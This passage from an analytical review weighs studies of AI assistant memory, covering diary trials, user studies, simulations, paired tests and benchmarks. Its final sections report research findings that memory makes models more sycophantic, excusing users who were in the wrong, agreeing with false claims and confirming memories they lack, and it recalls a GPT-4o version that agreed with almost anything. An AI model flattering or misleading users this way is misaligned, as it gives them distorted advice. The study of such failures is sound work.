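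The gap between recall and use also appears outside diaries. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences of invented users. To test recall, a system might be asked whether a user with a pollen allergy has seasonal allergies. To test use, it might be asked to help plan a spring picnic, with no mention of the allergy. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history in its context window, acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall. Systems did worst with preferences about health and therapy, where an overlooked detail could do the most harm.

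*We Are What We Remember* (2026) found a similar gap in role-play with fictional characters. The difference between answering questions about the past and drawing on it in a scene was at least 20.1 percentage points for every memory system it compared. Failures to draw on the past lower a in the formula for the usefulness cost, where a is the share of relevant sessions in which an assistant finds the information and uses it well. As models improve, both a and the usefulness cost of switching memory off should rise.

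### Paid diarists and ordinary users

Participants had to spend at least an hour a month with Luke and write about 2,000 words in English. They earned 3,000 yen an hour, or 12,000 yen (about $80) over the four months. The pay gave them a reason to come back even if they were tired of Luke's forgetfulness, so the trial cannot measure retention.

The requirement also makes the engagement figures harder to interpret. Between the first month and the last, sessions fell from 13.4 to 10.3 per user, while the average session grew from 152 words to 245. Sumida and colleagues interpret this as people becoming more involved, but people trying to reach a monthly word count in fewer sittings would produce the same pattern.

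The sample was narrow, since the researchers recruited through a Japanese platform, about half the participants lived in East Asia, and 37 of the 40 were women. The kind of product probably matters more for estimating the usefulness cost. A diarist describing a bad day may be content with a sympathetic reply that doesn't draw on the past, but the diver in OpenAI's example needs a reply that takes the camera into account in order to buy the right trigger.

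Even among the diarists, an average near zero could hide people who benefit. Of the 29 users in the main analysis, 11 gave higher ratings when Luke had more than the summary. But the 29 users averaged only about seven summary-only sessions each, too few to tell whether those 11 valued the extra memory or had better days when Luke happened to have it.

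## Short user studies that compare memory with no memory

The diary trial by Sumida and colleagues had no condition without memory, but several shorter studies compare memory with none. In the small ones, people clearly prefer the assistant that remembers. Two much larger randomised trials showed no clear gain in how useful or appealing people found the assistant. Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies were designed.

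### How to make the comparison fair

In the usual design, each person does similar tasks with two assistants, one with memory and a standard one without it. The tasks have to differ, because someone who has fixed a piece of code will fix it faster the second time. The study compares each person's results with the two assistants, as in the diary trial, so it needs fewer participants. If ρ is the correlation between a person's scores with the two assistants, the study needs (1 − ρ)/2 times as many people as one that gives each assistant to a separate group. When ρ is 0.5, 20 people give as precise an estimate as two groups of 40.

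The order in which participants use the assistants matters because people improve with practice. Suppose memory shortens a task by two minutes and practice shortens it by three. If everyone used the assistant without memory first, memory would appear to save five minutes. If half the participants started with each assistant, memory would appear to save five minutes in one half and add one minute in the other, and the average would be the correct saving of two minutes.

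Varying the order of the conditions doesn't prevent carry-over. An assistant without memory may be more annoying to someone who has just used one with memory. Using separate groups avoids this problem but requires a larger sample.

Blinding means keeping participants from knowing which version they are using. This is hard in memory studies because participants can tell that an assistant has memory when it mentions last week's conversation. Researchers can still hide the purpose of the study, leave questions about memory until the end, and give the finished work to graders who don't know which version each participant used.

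The standard assistant should also come with a good memory-free alternative, or the study will overstate the usefulness cost.

The two assistants should perform equally well in the first session, because the memory assistant has nothing stored yet. If they don't, something other than memory is affecting the results.

### Nineteen people over three sessions

Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026), in *MULTISESSIONCOLLAB*, recruited 19 university volunteers with backgrounds in computer science and electrical engineering. Each person completed three coding sessions in a row with each of two assistants, one with memory and one without, then three more with each on a mixture of writing, maths and coding. After each session, the assistant with memory wrote notes on the user's preferences, which it read in the next session. The 12 sessions took about an hour and a half, an average of seven or eight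 minutes each, including a survey.

The researchers assigned participants their preferences. In the coding tasks, participants had to insist on things like a plain-language outline before the code and variable names written like "totalPrice". In the mixed tasks, they had to get a general plan and a comparison of approaches before any details.

By the third session, the median coding conversation took 6 turns with memory and 10 without, and the median mixed-task conversation took 4 with memory and 8 without. A turn appears to be one message from either side, since a single question and answer counts as two in the paper's simulations, so users with memory sent about two fewer messages per session.

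The table shows the means. Satisfaction is on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Session 1, memory / none | Session 3, memory / none | Difference in session 3 (rough 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns, coding | 7.95 / 9.68 | 6.26 / 10.05 | −3.8 (−6.4 to −1.2) |
| Turns, mixed | 7.68 / 8.68 | 4.68 / 7.05 | −2.4 (−4.4 to −0.4) |
| Satisfaction, coding | 3.42 / 3.79 | 3.89 / 2.63 | +1.3 (+0.6 to +1.9) |
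| Satisfaction, mixed | 3.63 / 3.37 | 4.26 / 2.53 | +1.7 (+1.0 to +2.4) |

The intervals are based on the standard deviations in the paper's appendix and on the assumption that a person's scores with the two assistants were unrelated. If people who rated one assistant highly also tended to rate the other highly, the true intervals are narrower. The differences in satisfaction are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the study's design could account for part of them.

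Conversations with the memory assistant were already shorter in the first session, by 1.7 turns for coding and 1.0 for mixed tasks. Mehri and colleagues list the standard assistant before the memory assistant for both kinds of task and don't say whether they varied the order. If everyone used the standard assistant first, practice would explain the early gap, although a gap of that size could also be chance. Subtracting the early gap reduces the third-session saving to 2.1 turns for coding and 1.4 for mixed tasks, or roughly one message from the user. In the second mixed session, conversations were no shorter with memory, averaging 5.8 turns with it and 5.7 without.

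Most of the difference in coding satisfaction came from ratings of the standard assistant, which fell by 1.16 points between the first session and the third, while ratings of the memory assistant rose by 0.47. The standard assistant had no less information about the user in the third session than in the first. Participants had probably grown tired of repeating themselves, which is a real drawback of missing memory. But after every session, the survey also included questions about how well the assistant had remembered their preferences and whether they expected it to improve. These questions made the purpose of the study obvious and may have encouraged participants to give the standard assistant lower ratings.

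Another of the survey's scales, which rated how well the assistant followed the participant's preferences, directly favoured memory. A score of 3 meant that the assistant followed all of them once told, and a 4 or 5 meant that it followed them without being told. An assistant that starts each session with no knowledge of the user can score above 3 only if its default behaviour happens to suit that user. In the third coding session, the standard assistant averaged 2.63, close to the highest score it could be expected to get, and the memory assistant averaged 3.89.

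The study also lacked a good memory-free alternative. Its instructions told participants to avoid copying and pasting unless necessary, for instance when a task included code. Participants could type their preferences at the start of a session, but they were discouraged from pasting in a prepared list, which is probably the easiest substitute for this kind of memory. Such a list might have worked at least as well as memory, since some participants remarked that the preferences the assistant had learned were less effective than those they restated during the session.

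Here p, the share of sessions in which earlier information is relevant, was 1, because the same preferences applied in every session. Real users would also not bother to enforce a naming style they didn't care about. Both differences make memory look more valuable than it would be in ordinary use. On the other hand, participants had received their preferences that same day, so the study could not measure how much memory helps someone who has forgotten what they said months ago.

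### Simulated users who reject correct answers

Mehri and colleagues ran a much larger version of the experiment, using a language model to simulate 100 users. Each user had three preferences and worked through 20 problems from each of five standard tests, for a total of 10,000 sessions per assistant. The table shows the average share of problems solved.

| Model | Without memory | With memory | Change |
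|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 41.8% | 46.4% | +4.6 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42.4% | 45.5% | +3.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.0% | 35.5% | +1.5 points |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 36.2% | 35.2% | −1.0 point |

Qwen scored one point lower with memory, a drop small enough to be chance. The researchers then trained it to write better notes, rewarding notes that covered every preference the user had stated and invented none. Its score with memory rose to 39.6%, 3.4 points above the original model without memory. The value of a memory feature therefore depends heavily on what the system writes down.

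The simulation's scoring favours memory. Each simulated user keeps a draft answer, which the researchers mark at the end. The user adds to the draft only when a reply is both helpful and in the preferred style, and complains if the right answer comes in the wrong style. The session ends after at most ten exchanges. An assistant that remembers the style wastes fewer of them, so it scores higher even if it is no better at solving the problem.

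This rule has a large effect. On a test of medical exam questions, Llama-3.3-70B scored 80.5% when the simulated users had no preferences and 45.8% when they did. Memory raised the second score to 50.0%, recovering about 4 of the 35 points lost. A real student is unlikely to discard a correct answer because it lacks a summary at the end. The researchers acknowledge that real people may still learn from such replies, and say they chose the rule to isolate how well an assistant follows preferences.

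The paper also contains a comparison that nearly tests custom instructions. In one condition, the assistant had no memory but received the user's preferences in writing. The figures below are averages over the five tests for Llama-3.3-70B.

| | Problems solved | Times the user had to enforce a preference | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 41.8% | 3.0 | 16.0 |
| Memory | 46.4% | 2.0 | 14.5 |
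| Preferences supplied in writing | 46.3% | 1.6 | 14.2 |

The assistant with memory scored 4.6 points higher than the assistant with neither memory nor written preferences, but barely higher than the one given written preferences. Users with written preferences also made fewer corrections. In this simulation, users who switched memory off could keep nearly all of its benefit by writing down three preferences once. Real users may find that harder, since they don't always know their preferences until an assistant goes against them.

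Supplying old conversations worked less well. When Llama-3.3-70B received the full history on the medical questions, it solved 44.1% of them, fewer than with no history, and its answers often became incoherent. The history averaged about 21,700 tokens, compared with 216 for the notes. Newer models handle long texts better, so pasting in old chats may now be a better alternative than this result suggests.

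### Four memory systems and four fictional users

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, tested whether memory helps an assistant learn how someone likes to be helped, such as how much explanation they want or whether it should ask before acting. Their four users were also simulated. The researchers based them on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*, and changed the names so that a model could not guess their preferences from what it had learned about the shows in training.

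Each user had 14 kinds of preference, with separate settings for work and personal life. The assistant worked with each user for 99 sessions, which covered four months of the character's life and included five events that changed a preference. In test sessions, the assistant then had to choose the setting the user would want. The table averages the results over four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

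| Memory | Chose the right setting | Right for both work and personal life, where they differed | Right both before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Notes file, read in full | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| Search of past messages | 49.9% | 20.8% | 15.0% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% | 22.2% | 14.2% |
| MemOS | 50.0% | 19.9% | 10.8% |
| Told the right setting | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

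Choosing at random would have been right 45.2% of the time. Only the notes file was clearly better than no memory, by 9.6 points (95% interval 3.9 to 15.6). The gain was about 20 points for one user but 4 or 5 for two others, so the study's four users are too few to estimate what a typical person would gain.

The other three systems rely on retrieval, which mostly found what the user had worked on earlier and missed what the user had said about the assistant's behaviour. In a sample of test sessions, an applicable preference reached the assistant in 7 of 334 cases with these systems and in 60 of 111 with the notes file. One user had objected to an unprompted reminder. All the systems had stored the objection, but only the assistant with the notes file received it before deciding whether to send another.

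The notes file also caused errors. In 26.9% of the cases where a user wanted different things at work and at home, the assistant applied the preference from one setting to the other. It did worse on these cases than it did with no memory.

After each final test, the model simulating the user also rated, from 1 to 5, how well the assistant had met the preference in question. Average ratings for the four models ranged from 3.59 to 3.62 with the notes file, from 3.20 to 3.34 with the other memory systems, and from 3.19 to 3.39 with no memory. The simulator had been given the preference it was rating, so these scores measure compliance with that preference and are not evidence that people would be more satisfied.

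An assistant that was told the right setting chose it almost every time, far more often than an assistant using any of the memory systems. This result overstates what custom instructions could do, because the assistant received the one relevant preference just before it had to choose. A real user would have to write down all 28 preferences in advance and update them after each change. The assistant might still not follow them. For the five hardest settings, such as keeping replies terse, only 60% of replies were satisfactory even when the assistant had chosen the right setting.

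### What larger randomised trials found

*Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, gives the best evidence on whether people find a chatbot with memory more useful. It analysed 992 people who talked with a chatbot about personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that received summaries of their earlier conversations, one that received a summary of a questionnaire they had completed beforehand, or one that received neither.

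Participants rated the chatbot with memory as more personalised than the standard one, by 0.67 standard deviations. Usefulness ratings rose over the five days in all three groups. They rose slightly faster with memory, but the difference could be due to chance. Based on this estimate, memory probably added no more than about half a point to the rise by the fifth day.

The questionnaire is another stand-in for custom instructions. It typically took 26 minutes to complete, and the chatbot based on it seemed about as personalised as the one with memory. That chatbot's usefulness ratings did not rise reliably faster than the standard chatbot's either.

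There was little need for memory in the conversations because each day had a new topic, such as setting boundaries or repairing a strained relationship, and participants had time to explain their situation in the chat. A trial in which people returned to one unfinished project every day might have produced a different result.

On the first day, before the memory chatbot had stored any memories, people using it were less inclined to take its advice than people using the standard one. The researchers suggest this was because its instructions told it to personalise its replies. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the stored information with the effect of those instructions. Giving every group the same instructions would have separated the two.

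*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a longer trial, in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers mainly studied what happens when a chatbot tries to form a relationship with its user, but they also randomly varied whether it had access to earlier chats. According to *Tailored to you*, memory had no detectable effect on how engaging or likeable people found the chatbot, or on their social and emotional health, but it did make them see the chatbot more as a friend than as a tool. A developer worried about emotional dependence might count that as a reason to leave memory out.

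The choice of question can also make a small study's results look dramatic. In *M2HRI* (2026), apparently 15 people rated groups of robots with and without long-term memory. Memory raised ratings by 3.27 standard deviations for the robots' awareness of participants' preferences, 1.68 for their recall, and only 0.80 for how natural the interaction felt. The first two questions come close to asking whether the robots had a memory, so the large effects mainly confirm that the feature worked.

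The results of the small and large studies may both be correct for the tasks they used. Mehri and colleagues' participants needed the same information in every session, while the people discussing relationships seldom needed information from earlier sessions.

### Studies in which everyone had memory

Some studies gave every participant an assistant with memory, so they can't estimate how much less useful the assistant would be without it. They can still show how memory fails and what people notice about it.

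For *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents*, Westhäußer, Minker and Zepf (2025) asked seven people to talk to a chatbot for about ten minutes a day over five days. Three stopped after the first day. The other four all said its recall of earlier conversations was an important part of what made it feel personal. Three of the four found its replies long and generic, and three said it had trouble with vague follow-up questions such as "Is it helpful?". The praise for recall comes only from people who chose to continue, and it is unknown whether they would have liked the same chatbot less without memory.

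In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) recruited 24 people to use an emotional-support companion for 14 days. Five withdrew, leaving 19. The companion kept a summary of earlier days, up to 150 words long. Over 1,093 sessions, average helpfulness rose from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second, on a scale from 1 to 7. Users entered 4.3% less text per turn each day, so they entered about 43% less on the last day than on the first.

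Both trends could have arisen because the companion came to know its users and spared them from repeating themselves, but the interviews suggest other explanations. Nine people had adapted how they wrote to suit the companion. One said less because its advice had become repetitive. Another couldn't tell whether the companion had improved or they had become better at using it. The app's novelty may also have affected the ratings. A comparison group using the same companion without the summary would have shown how much memory contributed to each trend.

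The interviews are more informative about faults. Twelve of the 19 people said the companion had forgotten something they had told it, and one had to repeat everything she had explained that morning. Nine either described corrections that didn't last or gave up correcting it. It also remembered some things too rigidly, treating one user's occasional activities as daily habits. In the formula for the usefulness cost, such faults lower a, the share of relevant sessions in which memory works, and raise q, the share in which it does harm.

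Most of these complaints would not have appeared in usage logs alone. Users submitted only eight written corrections about memory, fewer than one per hundred sessions, partly because the app prompted them for a correction only after a low rating. A company that estimated memory errors from user corrections would probably underestimate them too.

*MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) had a comparison group, but it can't show how much memory of past conversations helps, because both groups' chatbots had it. Sixty adults used one of two stress-management chatbots for four weeks, one of which also used sleep and heart data from a smart ring. Perceived stress fell by 14.2% with the ring data and 3.6% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The groups may also have differed from the start, because the researchers did not assign people at random and one of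 the recruitment flyers advertised the ring.

### The main studies side by side

| Study | Sample | Duration | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehri and colleagues, user study | 19 people | About 1.5 hours, three sessions per condition | Notes on preferences or no memory | Turns and satisfaction in session 3 | 2.4 to 3.8 fewer turns; satisfaction 1.3 to 1.7 points higher out of 5 |
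| Mehri and colleagues, simulation | 100 simulated users | 20 sessions per test | Notes on preferences or no memory | Problems solved | From 1.0 point lower to 4.6 higher with untrained memory |
| Li and colleagues | 4 simulated users | 99 sessions | Four memory systems or no memory | Choice of the right preference | Notes file 9.6 points higher; the others about equal to no memory |
| *Tailored to you* | 992 people | 5 days | Memory, questionnaire or neither, at random | Perceived usefulness | Rose in every group; no reliable extra rise with memory |
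| *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* | 2,028 people | 4 weeks | Memory or none, at random | Appeal, social and emotional health | No detectable effect of memory |
| Westhäußer and colleagues | 7 people, 4 of whom finished | 5 days | None | Comments on personalisation | All four valued recall; three found replies long and generic |
| Quan and colleagues | 19 people | 14 days | None | Helpfulness and interviews | Helpfulness rose from 4.94 to 5.14 out of 7; 12 people reported forgotten context |
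| Shimgekar and colleagues | 60 people | 4 weeks | Memory with or without ring data, not at random | Perceived stress | Fell by 14.2% with ring data and 3.6% without; not significant |

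## Scoring the same requests with and without memory

In the studies above, people held a different conversation with each assistant, so the requests varied along with the memory. In a paired test, a model answers the same request twice, once with the user's memory and once without, and someone judges which answer is better. A company can run thousands of these comparisons without changing anyone's settings, but the result depends heavily on which requests it picks and who judges the answers.

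### How a paired test works

The test has five steps:

1. Pick a request from a user's history, and restore the user's memory to what it contained just before they sent it.
2. Have the same model write two answers under the same instructions, giving it the memory for only one of them.
3. Label the answers A and B in random order, without revealing which is which.
4. Ask the user which answer they would rather receive, or have a judge score both.
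5. Subtract the score without memory from the score with it, and average the differences over all the requests.

Restoring the old memory keeps later information out of the test. Suppose the diver in OpenAI's camera example asked a vague question in March and named the camera in the next message. Testing that question with April's memory would give the model the camera's name, which ChatGPT did not have when the diver asked, and wrongly count it as a benefit of memory.

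The labels don't fully conceal which answer used memory, because an answer that mentions the user's Sony camera obviously did. Models also word their answers differently each time, so people may prefer one of two answers even when neither used memory. Asking people to compare pairs of memory-free answers to the same request would show how often that happens.

A third answer would bring the test closer to measuring the usefulness lost when memory is disabled. The model would write it without memory, but the prompt would include the sentence the diver would have typed to name the camera, housing and flashes. The difference in quality between this answer and the one with memory is how much memory improves on what the diver could get by typing those details. The company would have to count the typing time separately.

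### Which requests to test

Let D be the average difference over all of a user's requests, and let r be the share of requests that need information from earlier conversations. Then

D = r × D_need + (1 − r) × D_other

where D_need is the average difference for requests that need memory and D_other is the average for the rest. A random sample of real requests estimates D, because it contains both kinds in their natural proportions. A sample made up only of requests that need memory estimates D_need, which is usually much larger.

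Suppose that 4% of requests need memory, that memory improves those answers by 40 points out of 100, and that irrelevant personal details make the other answers one point worse. Memory then raises the average score by 0.04 × 40 − 0.96 × 1 = 0.64 points. If the other answers get two points worse instead, memory lowers the average score by 0.32 points. A test with only requests that need memory would show a gain of 40 points in both cases.

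Random sampling is inefficient when r is small. If r is 4%, a random sample of 1,000 requests would include only about 40 that need memory. A company could instead test 500 requests that need memory and 500 that don't, then weight the two average scores by 4% and 96%. It would still need a random sample to estimate the 4%.

Many memory benchmarks contain only requests that need memory. *Personalize-then-Store* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives 20 simulated users long conversation histories and pairs each fact worth remembering with a question that an assistant can answer only if it has stored the fact. An assistant without memory would fail nearly all of these questions by design. The benchmark is useful for comparing memory systems, but it can't show how often real users ask such questions. The need for memory also differs between people. In the paper's example, Alice has a long-running recipe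 project but asks only one-off questions about travel, while Bob is planning a honeymoon and asks only one-off questions about recipes.

Even a random sample of real requests can favour memory, because people adapt their wording to what the assistant knows. Someone who relies on memory may write "my setup", and replaying that request without memory overstates the loss, since the person would soon learn to write fuller requests. Someone who has memory off names the equipment, so their requests already contain the context and replaying them with memory understates the gain. A company could sample from both groups and report the results separately.

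### OpenAI's tests of its own memory systems

OpenAI described three tests when it announced its new memory system in June 2026. One uses prompts that require facts about the user, such as the camera question. Another checks whether ChatGPT follows the user's preferences, for example by suggesting vegetarian meals to a vegetarian. The third uses prompts whose right answer changes over time, such as a request for takeaway food after the user has come home from Singapore.

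The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that the success rate for factual recall was 41.5% with the 2024 system, 67.9% with the 2025 one and 82.8% with the 2026 one. The score for following preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3% between 2024 and 2026. OpenAI calls the improvement on time-sensitive prompts "a substantial lift".

All three systems have memory, so none of the scores is for ChatGPT with memory off. Even the 2024 version could carry facts between chats, although OpenAI admits it was basic, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. The scores therefore show how much OpenAI has improved memory on tasks that need it.

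A memory-off score would be most informative for preferences. Without memory, ChatGPT should score close to zero on most factual prompts, because they depend on details it has to be told, such as which camera a user owns. But it may satisfy a preference by luck, for example by listing meal ideas that happen to be vegetarian. If 25% of answers without memory did so, the 2024 system's score of 31.4% would represent a gain of only about six points.

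Some of the improvement may have come from better language models. In the replays by Sumida and colleagues, a newer model made far more use of the same memory than an older one did. OpenAI doesn't specify in its description which model it paired with each memory system. Testing all three systems with one model would isolate the effect of memory.

The effect on an average conversation could be small. Behnam and colleagues found that a minimum of 3.4% of AI companion messages needed earlier context. If the same share of ChatGPT messages needed it, and all of them resembled OpenAI's factual prompts, the 14.9-point improvement between 2025 and 2026 would fix about one answer in 200. Going from no successful recall to 82.8% would fix about one in 36. ChatGPT's share could be quite different, since people use it for other things.

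### The same questions in 800 people's accounts

Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States. Each person pasted set questions into their own account and copied the answers into a survey. The researchers also sent the questions to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through a stateless interface, which keeps no information between requests.

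Nine of the 13 questions were requests for recommendations, such as films, restaurants or haircuts, and the answers from people's accounts were more varied than the stateless answers for all nine. When the question was about companies, Tesla appeared in 93% of stateless answers and 35% of answers from people's accounts. Patagonia appeared in 91% and 37%, respectively.

More varied recommendations might suit people's tastes better, but the participants did not rate them. Wang and colleagues also gave the stateless models descriptions of simulated users, and the recommendations tended to be even more varied than those from real accounts. Any personal details in the prompt can therefore add variety, whether or not they make the recommendations more useful.

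For questions with one right answer, more varied answers can mean more errors. Two of the 13 were multiple-choice medical questions, and people's accounts gave all four options as answers to one of them, so some users got a wrong answer. These two are not typical, because the researchers had picked questions that even the stateless models answered inconsistently. In a separate simulation with 514 exam questions, however, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored consistently lower when it had a simulated user's profile or chat history than in any of its stateless runs.

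The comparison is also between a chat app and a bare model, so memory is only one possible cause of any difference. A chat app adds its own instructions to each request and may include the user's custom instructions. A fairer test would be to submit the same question twice from the same account, once with memory on and once with it off, and have the user choose between the answers.

### Answers judged by the people whose memories they used

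*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* comes closer to this design. Each of its 87 participants built a profile by running a prompt in their own ChatGPT account, and added events from the past month. For each of their past queries, software retrieved nine entries from this material. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 then wrote one answer with the entries and one without.

In one example, a participant needed to finish a presentation and asked when to work on it. The retrieved entries recorded that the participant was most productive around noon and had played a football video game after work. With memory, the assistant suggested working from noon to 2 p.m. and polishing the slides later. Without memory, it suggested two blocks of work whenever the participant focused best, with a rehearsal in the evening. The participant rated the memory-free answer "much better" and gave no reason.

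Another participant asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting or over several evenings. Without memory, the model gave general advice and asked what "them" meant, which the participant could have answered in one line. With memory, it apparently took "them" to mean the Spider-Man trilogy listed in the entries and suggested one film a night. The participant slightly preferred the response with memory.

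Under instructions to use memories where appropriate, answers without memory were preferred by 41.9% to 38.7%, the narrow lead reported earlier. Under stricter instructions to use memories only when they would meaningfully improve the answer, answers with memory were preferred by 43.3% to 40.6%. Neither gap is clear evidence of a difference. The study kept 821 judgments, and if they were split equally among the three sets of instructions, the 95% interval for the first gap would run from about 14 points against memory to 7 points in its favour.

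The results also varied with the model that wrote the answers. The judgments missing from each row were ties.

| Model, ordinary instructions | Chose the memory-free answer | Chose the answer with memory | Lead for memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.5% | 48.1% | +11.6 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.9% | 44.1% | +9.2 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5% | 30.7% | −28.8 points |

If the judgments were split evenly, each model would have roughly 90, and only Gemini's gap would be too large to attribute to chance. No weighting of the three rows produces the overall 38.7% and 41.9%, so the overall figures may include other pairs, or one of the two sets of figures may contain an error. Still, the difference between Gemini and the other models suggests that the value of the same kind of memory depends on the model using it.

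The study's design limits what it can show about ChatGPT. The software always supplied nine entries, even when few were relevant to the question, whereas a commercial product might supply fewer. The profile and the queries came from the same ChatGPT history, so some entries may have recorded things the user said after sending the query. The interface didn't show participants which answer used memory, but they were told in the instructions that the answers differed in how they used it.

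People's choices were also fairly unstable. When ten participants judged 75 pairs again three days later, they favoured the same answer in 51 of them (68%). Random choices bring the two percentages closer together, so they can hide a real preference in either direction.

### Why a model makes a poor judge of memory

Having a language model choose between the answers is cheaper than asking users, but it can reverse the result. In 291 pairs of answers where people had a clear preference, they chose the answer with memory 45.0% of the time. GPT-5.2, given the same pairs and the user's memories, chose it 67.2% of the time.

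A second automatic judge, Skywork, chose the answer with memory in 81.1% of the pairs when it was given the user's memories, and in 19.6% when it wasn't. Neither figure is close to the users' 45.0%. A judge with access to the memories may reward an answer for matching them even when the user doesn't want to hear about them. A company relying on such a judge could keep personalizing its assistant and see its scores rise while users liked the answers less.

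The researchers therefore trained a reward model, a system that predicts which answer people will prefer. The model uses 12 features of the query and the two answers, such as their length and whether the memories are relevant. It predicted the user's choice in 72.8% of the pairs, compared with 58.1% for GPT-5.2. Always picking the answer without memory would have matched the user's choice in 55.0%.

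Memory appears to be worth more when an assistant uses it selectively. In these pairs, people would have received the answer they preferred 55.0% of the time from an assistant that never used memory, 45.0% from one that always used it, and 72.8% from one that followed the reward model's choice. But the reward model chooses by comparing both answers, and writing both takes roughly twice the computation of writing one. In Leike's terms, that is an alignment tax of about 100%. The researchers have not yet tested the method in a working assistant.

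Length and formatting can also bias the paired test. The two features with the most weight in the reward model were the number of headings and the length of the answer, and people tended to prefer answers with more of both. If memory makes answers longer, some of its apparent benefit may come from length alone. Asking the assistant for two answers of similar length and format would reduce this bias.

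### Outdated facts

A paired test can automatically count the harms from memory that users notice, because they choose the other answer, but it will miss the harms they don't notice. Venkatachary gives several examples of outdated or mistaken information in Gemini. The model may suggest an anniversary dinner with a former partner, which the user would spot at once. It may also wrongly treat the deadline for a graduate programme as past, and a user who believed this could miss the chance to apply.

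Other faults on Google's list include recommending the sequel to a book the user has returned and suggesting a steakhouse a week after the user said they don't usually eat steak. Google does not say how often any of these happen. OpenAI's time-sensitive test comes closer to a measurement, but it shows how well memory systems handle questions about changed circumstances, not how often outdated memories make ordinary answers worse. To measure that, a judge would need to check each answer against the user's current circumstances, which usually means asking the user.

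### Irrelevant personal references

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured how often assistants use personal information where it doesn't belong. It used 1,700 test questions written for 20 users, based on long invented conversations. Some questions had nothing to do with the user's interests, and others only seemed related to them. The benchmark also tested whether the assistant gave nearly identical answers to different questions, agreed with false claims, or confirmed memories it didn't have.

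The table shows GPT-4o-mini's scores, where 100 is best. "Simple search" retrieves stored passages that resemble the question, and the other three are more elaborate memory systems. The last row comes from a separate test of how well each system recalled facts.

| | No memory | Simple search | Mem0 | MemU | MemOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 99.9 | 77.6 | 48.2 | 38.0 | 42.7 |
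| Questions that only seem related | 99.6 | 59.0 | 46.2 | 37.4 | 36.6 |
| Variety of answers | 71.9 | 63.3 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 54.7 |
| Resisting false claims | 81.0 | 38.6 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 39.2 |
| Rejecting false memories | 68.5 | 26.8 | 22.2 | 22.3 | 23.4 |
| Recall of facts | – | 48.7 | 6.1 | 56.8 | 77.9 |

Across all the models and memory systems, memory lowered the overall score by 26.2% to 61.1%. The first two rows make the harm look larger than it would be in normal use, because an assistant with no memory can hardly mention irrelevant memories and so scores close to 100 by design. The researchers also wrote the questions to provoke mistakes. These tests have the opposite bias to OpenAI's, and neither set estimates the average value of memory.

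The result for false claims is harder to dismiss, because an assistant without memory can also agree with a false statement. GPT-4o-mini's score fell by about half or more with three of the four memory systems, and by 45% with the other. It is less clear that memory explains the low scores on the false-memory test. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 26.4 on that test without memory, and between 14.0 and 17.1 with it.

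MemOS recalled facts much better than simple search did, but it also made more irrelevant references, so OpenAI's recall scores could have risen while irrelevant references became more common. But better recall isn't necessarily the cause, since Mem0 had by far the worst recall in the table and still did worse than simple search on both kinds of irrelevant question.

Hu and colleagues trace much of the problem to systems that retrieve memories even when none are relevant. They also found that the models gave retrieved memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question, after adjusting for length. Attention measures how strongly a model weighs each part of the text while it writes. High attention doesn't prove that a memory changed the answer, but the pattern fits the test results.

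### Greater agreement with the user

People may prefer an answer because it flatters them, so asking them to choose between answers can make a harm look like a benefit. OpenAI's A/B tests had this problem with the version of GPT-4o that agreed with almost anything. A net score therefore needs a separate test for sycophancy.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested this with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American college students asked a chatbot their ordinary questions, an average of 90 each. The researchers then asked five models for advice about ten personal conflicts, with and without a student's past chats or a memory profile made from them. They adapted the conflicts from Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic only if it didn't even hint that the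 person had done anything wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with past chats | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

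Gemini excused the person in about three out of ten answers without a memory profile and about three out of four with one. The changes come from a statistical model and strictly apply only to students who were neither men nor liberals, although neither trait made a significant difference. GPT-4o scored the answers and matched the majority verdict of three human annotators in 81.5% of a sample.

For three of the models, the short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversations behind it. This is surprising, since a profile made from those chats should contain no extra facts. It may be because the profile came with a prompt about personalising the answer, while the chats were supplied as ordinary conversation. If so, part of the profile's effect comes from the prompt and would shrink with different wording. Length also matters, as sycophancy rose by 9 points in Gemini and 15 in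 Llama when the added conversations contained nothing about the user.

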